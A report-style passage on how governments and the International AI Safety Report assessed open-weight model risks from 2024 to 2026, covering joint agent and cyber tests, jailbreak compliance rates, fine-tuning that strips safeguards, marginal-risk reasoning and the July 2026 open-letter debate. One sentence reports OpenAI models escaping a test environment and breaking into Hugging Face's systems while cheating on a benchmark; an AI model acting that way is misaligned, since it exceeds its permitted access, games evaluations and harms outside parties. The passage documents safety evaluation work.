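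The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the part on fraud and data leaks, the closed Model A behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the open Model B in about 23%.

The comparison can't show that open models are less safe, because Model B was also smaller than Model A. The institutes counted some bungled harmless tasks as failures, so a less capable model would score lower even if it were no more likely to attempt harmful tasks. South Korea's institute separately tested six open-weight models and found that the larger ones generally did better, though one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. Size may therefore explain part of the gap between A and B.

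In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models ten attempts at each task. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, Model E solved 39 in some attempts but not in others, and the same was true of Model F on 45. Testing each task only once would have missed many of these successes, and someone with a downloaded copy can try as often as their computing power allows. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference.

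The institutes varied the prompts, the tools and the randomness of the models' answers. They reported no tests of a retrained model, although they had open models on their own machines.

The US did not take part in the third exercise, though the cybersecurity tests used software from its institute. American officials attended the accompanying meeting in Vancouver, according to Australia's Department of Industry.

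### A new name and a guide to testing

In December 2025 the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name, and the UK became its coordinator. The change reflected the group's "evolving priorities", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

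The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the Trump administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

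The Network finished its first best-practice document, written for outside evaluators, in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, find a model's best possible performance and keep proper logs. Much of this follows directly from the problems with the 2024 Llama tests. The UK institute's summary does not mention open weights and names agents as the next priority.

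### Chinese open models, tested outside the Network

The United States has also tested Chinese open-weight models on its own. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the first results, on three DeepSeek models, came out in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

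That difference matters to a business that runs DeepSeek's model unmodified, but less for deliberate misuse, because users can train the refusals out of American open models too. The evaluation also had a commercial and political purpose that the Network's exercises lacked. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Later evaluations focused more on the models' capabilities. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). In July 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

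The same month, the US and UK institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the testers had given it initial access and the network was deliberately vulnerable.

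Two governments measured a dangerous ability in a named model and published the result while its developer, Moonshot, could still have withheld the weights. This came closer to the testing discussed at Bletchley than anything the Network had done. Neither government could make Moonshot wait, and the company later released the weights.

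## The International AI Safety Report's analysis of open-weight risks, 2024 to 2026

Joint tests like the one on Kimi K3 show what a particular model can do, but not how much publishing its weights adds to the danger. The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, has tried to answer that broader question.

### Who writes the Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report. Independent experts write it and control its content, and a panel of government nominees comments on drafts. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated panel members for the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). China's nominee was Yi Zeng, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable that warned most strongly about open models. Two senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhipu was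 among the companies that reviewed the text.

The experts summarise research and do not recommend specific policies, so a government can support the Report without changing its position on open release.

The interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The January 2025 edition added a section on open-weight models, and Bengio lists them in his foreword among the topics that the experts had added since the interim edition.

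Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the same countries, except the United States, on the panel for the second full edition. China still had a nominee.

### The January 2025 analysis

The experts began by replacing the choice between open and closed with seven levels of access.

| What outsiders can do | Example given in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model is for internal use | Flamingo (Google) |
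| Use it through one application | Midjourney |
| Send it requests from their own software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
| Also fine-tune it on the developer's service | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
| Download the weights | Llama 3 (Meta), Mixtral (Mistral) |
| Download weights, data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Download everything, with no limits on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

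Many of the risks begin at the fifth level, when the weights become public, but the full benefits come only at later levels, when researchers also have the training data and code. Licence restrictions may deter people who fear being sued, but they do not physically stop anyone from misusing a downloaded model.

The best-supported benefit of open weights is wider access to advanced models. Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million in computing power to train, far more than most universities, companies or even some states could pay. With open weights, they can adapt a finished model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, and more people can check the model for faults.

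The experts were less sure how open weights affect competition. They expected more competition among application makers, since open weights help small companies build applications, but could not tell what would happen among model developers. Releasing a model's weights may strengthen the company that releases them. Meta, for example, could use outsiders' improvements to Llama for free and recruit people who already knew its technology.

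The International AI Safety Report named misuse as the main risk of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and run the models privately. The UK government gave the same reasons in 2023. Weaknesses found in an open model can also help attackers break closed ones.

A model's faults, such as bias or being easy to trick, also spread to the products that other companies build on it, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the experts noted that even Llama 3.1 405B fits on a USB stick.

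These facts limit what governments can enforce. The experts said, for example, that requiring permanent watermarks in generated text or restricting fine-tuning would not work for open models. Developers can still filter the training data or test the model before release, and warn users about faults afterwards. The experts also described an early-stage design that would separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest, so that a company could publish only the safe part. They concluded that governments with different priorities would reach different answers on release.

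### Marginal risk

In 2023 GitHub's Peter Cihon had asked about the marginal risk of open release. By January 2025, Bengio reported a "high-level consensus" that this was the right question. The experts defined marginal risk as the added risk of releasing AI openly, compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies:

Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

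To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. With only search engines and textbooks, 4 would succeed. Closed models usually refuse to help, but not always, so with them available 5 would succeed. If a company then published the weights of a new model, 6 would succeed.

The marginal risk of the release is 6 − 5 = 1 attack a year compared with a world that already has closed models, and 6 − 4 = 2 compared with a world without AI. The definition allows either baseline, so two analysts could correctly report figures that differ by a factor of two. Marginal risk can also be negative. If defenders used the same weights to stop two of the six attacks, four would succeed, and the marginal risk compared with the closed-model world would be 4 − 5 = −1.

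There is little real evidence on the risks of open-weight models. Studies of chatbots from 2023 found that people with AI were not much better at finding information about biological weapons than people with only the internet. Those studies did not compare open models with closed ones, and they soon went out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. Those protections included real-time monitoring, which a company cannot impose on downloaded weights.

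The clearest case of added harm comes from the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which several studies found had greatly increased the production of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

#### When small increases add up

The concept has a weakness that appears over several releases. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a government allows any release that adds no more than one successful attack a year, and five companies publish models one after another.

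| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Marginal risk | Total added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Every release passes, and the number of attacks doubles. Each model raises the baseline for the next one, so the rule never blocks anything.

In 2025 the Report's own experts called this a "boiling frog" scenario and said that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. If the government in the example had allowed a total of three extra attacks, it would have blocked release D. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put the warning among the section's key findings.

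A defender of the marginal-risk approach can reply that blocking D does not undo the release of A, B and C, whose weights are already public. The government would prevent only the one attack that D adds, and would lose all of D's benefits. This is a good reply when a company is deciding about a single model, but a weaker one when a government is writing a rule in advance, because the government can still choose how many such releases to allow.

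Another answer, in the 2025 edition, is that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example, a defence that stopped one more attack after each release would keep the number at 5. This works only if defences keep pace, which is more likely in some fields than in others.

Meta's 2026 framework avoids the problem by leaving general-purpose AI out of its baseline, which therefore does not rise with each release.

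### How far open models are behind

The gap between open and closed models affects how much a new release adds. Defenders can also use it to estimate how long they have before people can use today's best abilities without safeguards.

*Beyond the Binary* reports that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Bengio and colleagues reported in the Second Key Update that by November 2025 the gap was less than a year and shrinking. The 2026 edition gives the same estimate and attributes much of the change to Chinese developers, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI had also released its first open-weight language models since 2019. The estimate is based on an Epoch index that combines 39 benchmarks. The caption to the index's chart gives the gap as about one year, so "less than a year" is approximate.

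In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier on hacking tasks alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

To get this figure, AISI tested an open model, found the closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test:

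- **Short tasks:** 70 problems at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert, with five attempts at each.
- **Simulated networks:** longer attacks that the model has to plan and carry out alone. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, four months after that model's release in February. On the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it, in November 2025.

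DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. The headline figure therefore describes the best open model better than open models in general.

AISI itself listed several limits of its results. It had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. It had used only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders, and the results apply only to hacking.

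Models released only months apart can also differ greatly in ability. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

In a test later that month, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, so open models had advanced again within weeks. But the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while NIST reported that the most capable models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so these figures compare the models' capabilities, and members of the public would get less help from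 the closed models.

Lower prices also narrow the gap. One attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

### Safeguards that resist modification

In 2025 the International AI Safety Report identified the effect of open-weight models on competition as the main gap in the evidence about them. By 2026 the main gap was whether safeguards can survive retraining in practice, which would make open releases much less dangerous.

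How well a safeguard works depends heavily on when developers add it. They can train a finished model to suppress harmful knowledge, but the Second Key Update reports that other researchers reversed such methods with fewer than 100 training examples. This was possible because the knowledge was still in the model.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this together. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they found that it could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added later, with no significant loss of performance. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report repeats this result but adds that filtering may also affect useful abilities.

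Bengio and colleagues found signs that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Hacking is harder to filter out because a model learns it partly from the programming knowledge that makes it valuable, and a developer cannot remove all of that knowledge and still sell a good coding assistant. Filtering, the most promising safeguard, is probably least useful against hacking, the field in which AISI measured the gap.

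OpenAI used some of these techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models. It then retrained the models as an attacker might and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard OpenAI tried to reach the threshold. AISI considers the two most important measures for open models to be filtering and tests of this kind by auditors with full access to the weights.

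In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues come close to a recommendation. They write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", and that the tests should account for retraining. They add that this may be difficult because developers cannot always predict what a model will be able to do.

### The open letter of July 2026

Supporters of open release made their case again in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models in general performance, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Mozilla, published Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

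The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they made three main arguments against prohibition. The first was that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. The other two, familiar from 2023, were that outsiders can find faults in an open model and that depending on a few closed models is risky because they can fail too.

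Events that month supported the last point. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Keeping the weights private had not prevented a serious failure, although a developer that holds the only copies can at least shut the models down.

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals, who would ignore it.

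Amodei disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories used the example of cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes find and repair a flaw within days. Each side chose a field that suits its argument, and may be right about that field. If both are, a single rule for all open models would be too strict for some dangers or too lax for others.

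Both sides also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from cheap open models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

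In practice, the signatories and Amodei disagree about timing. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but evidence of harm from an open model comes after people already have copies. Amodei wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine whether openness adds risk.

Amodei acknowledged that such tests would have to be global to work. He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, because it has the same interest in avoiding them. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came from Chinese companies, so a rule that applied only to American developers would not have covered them.
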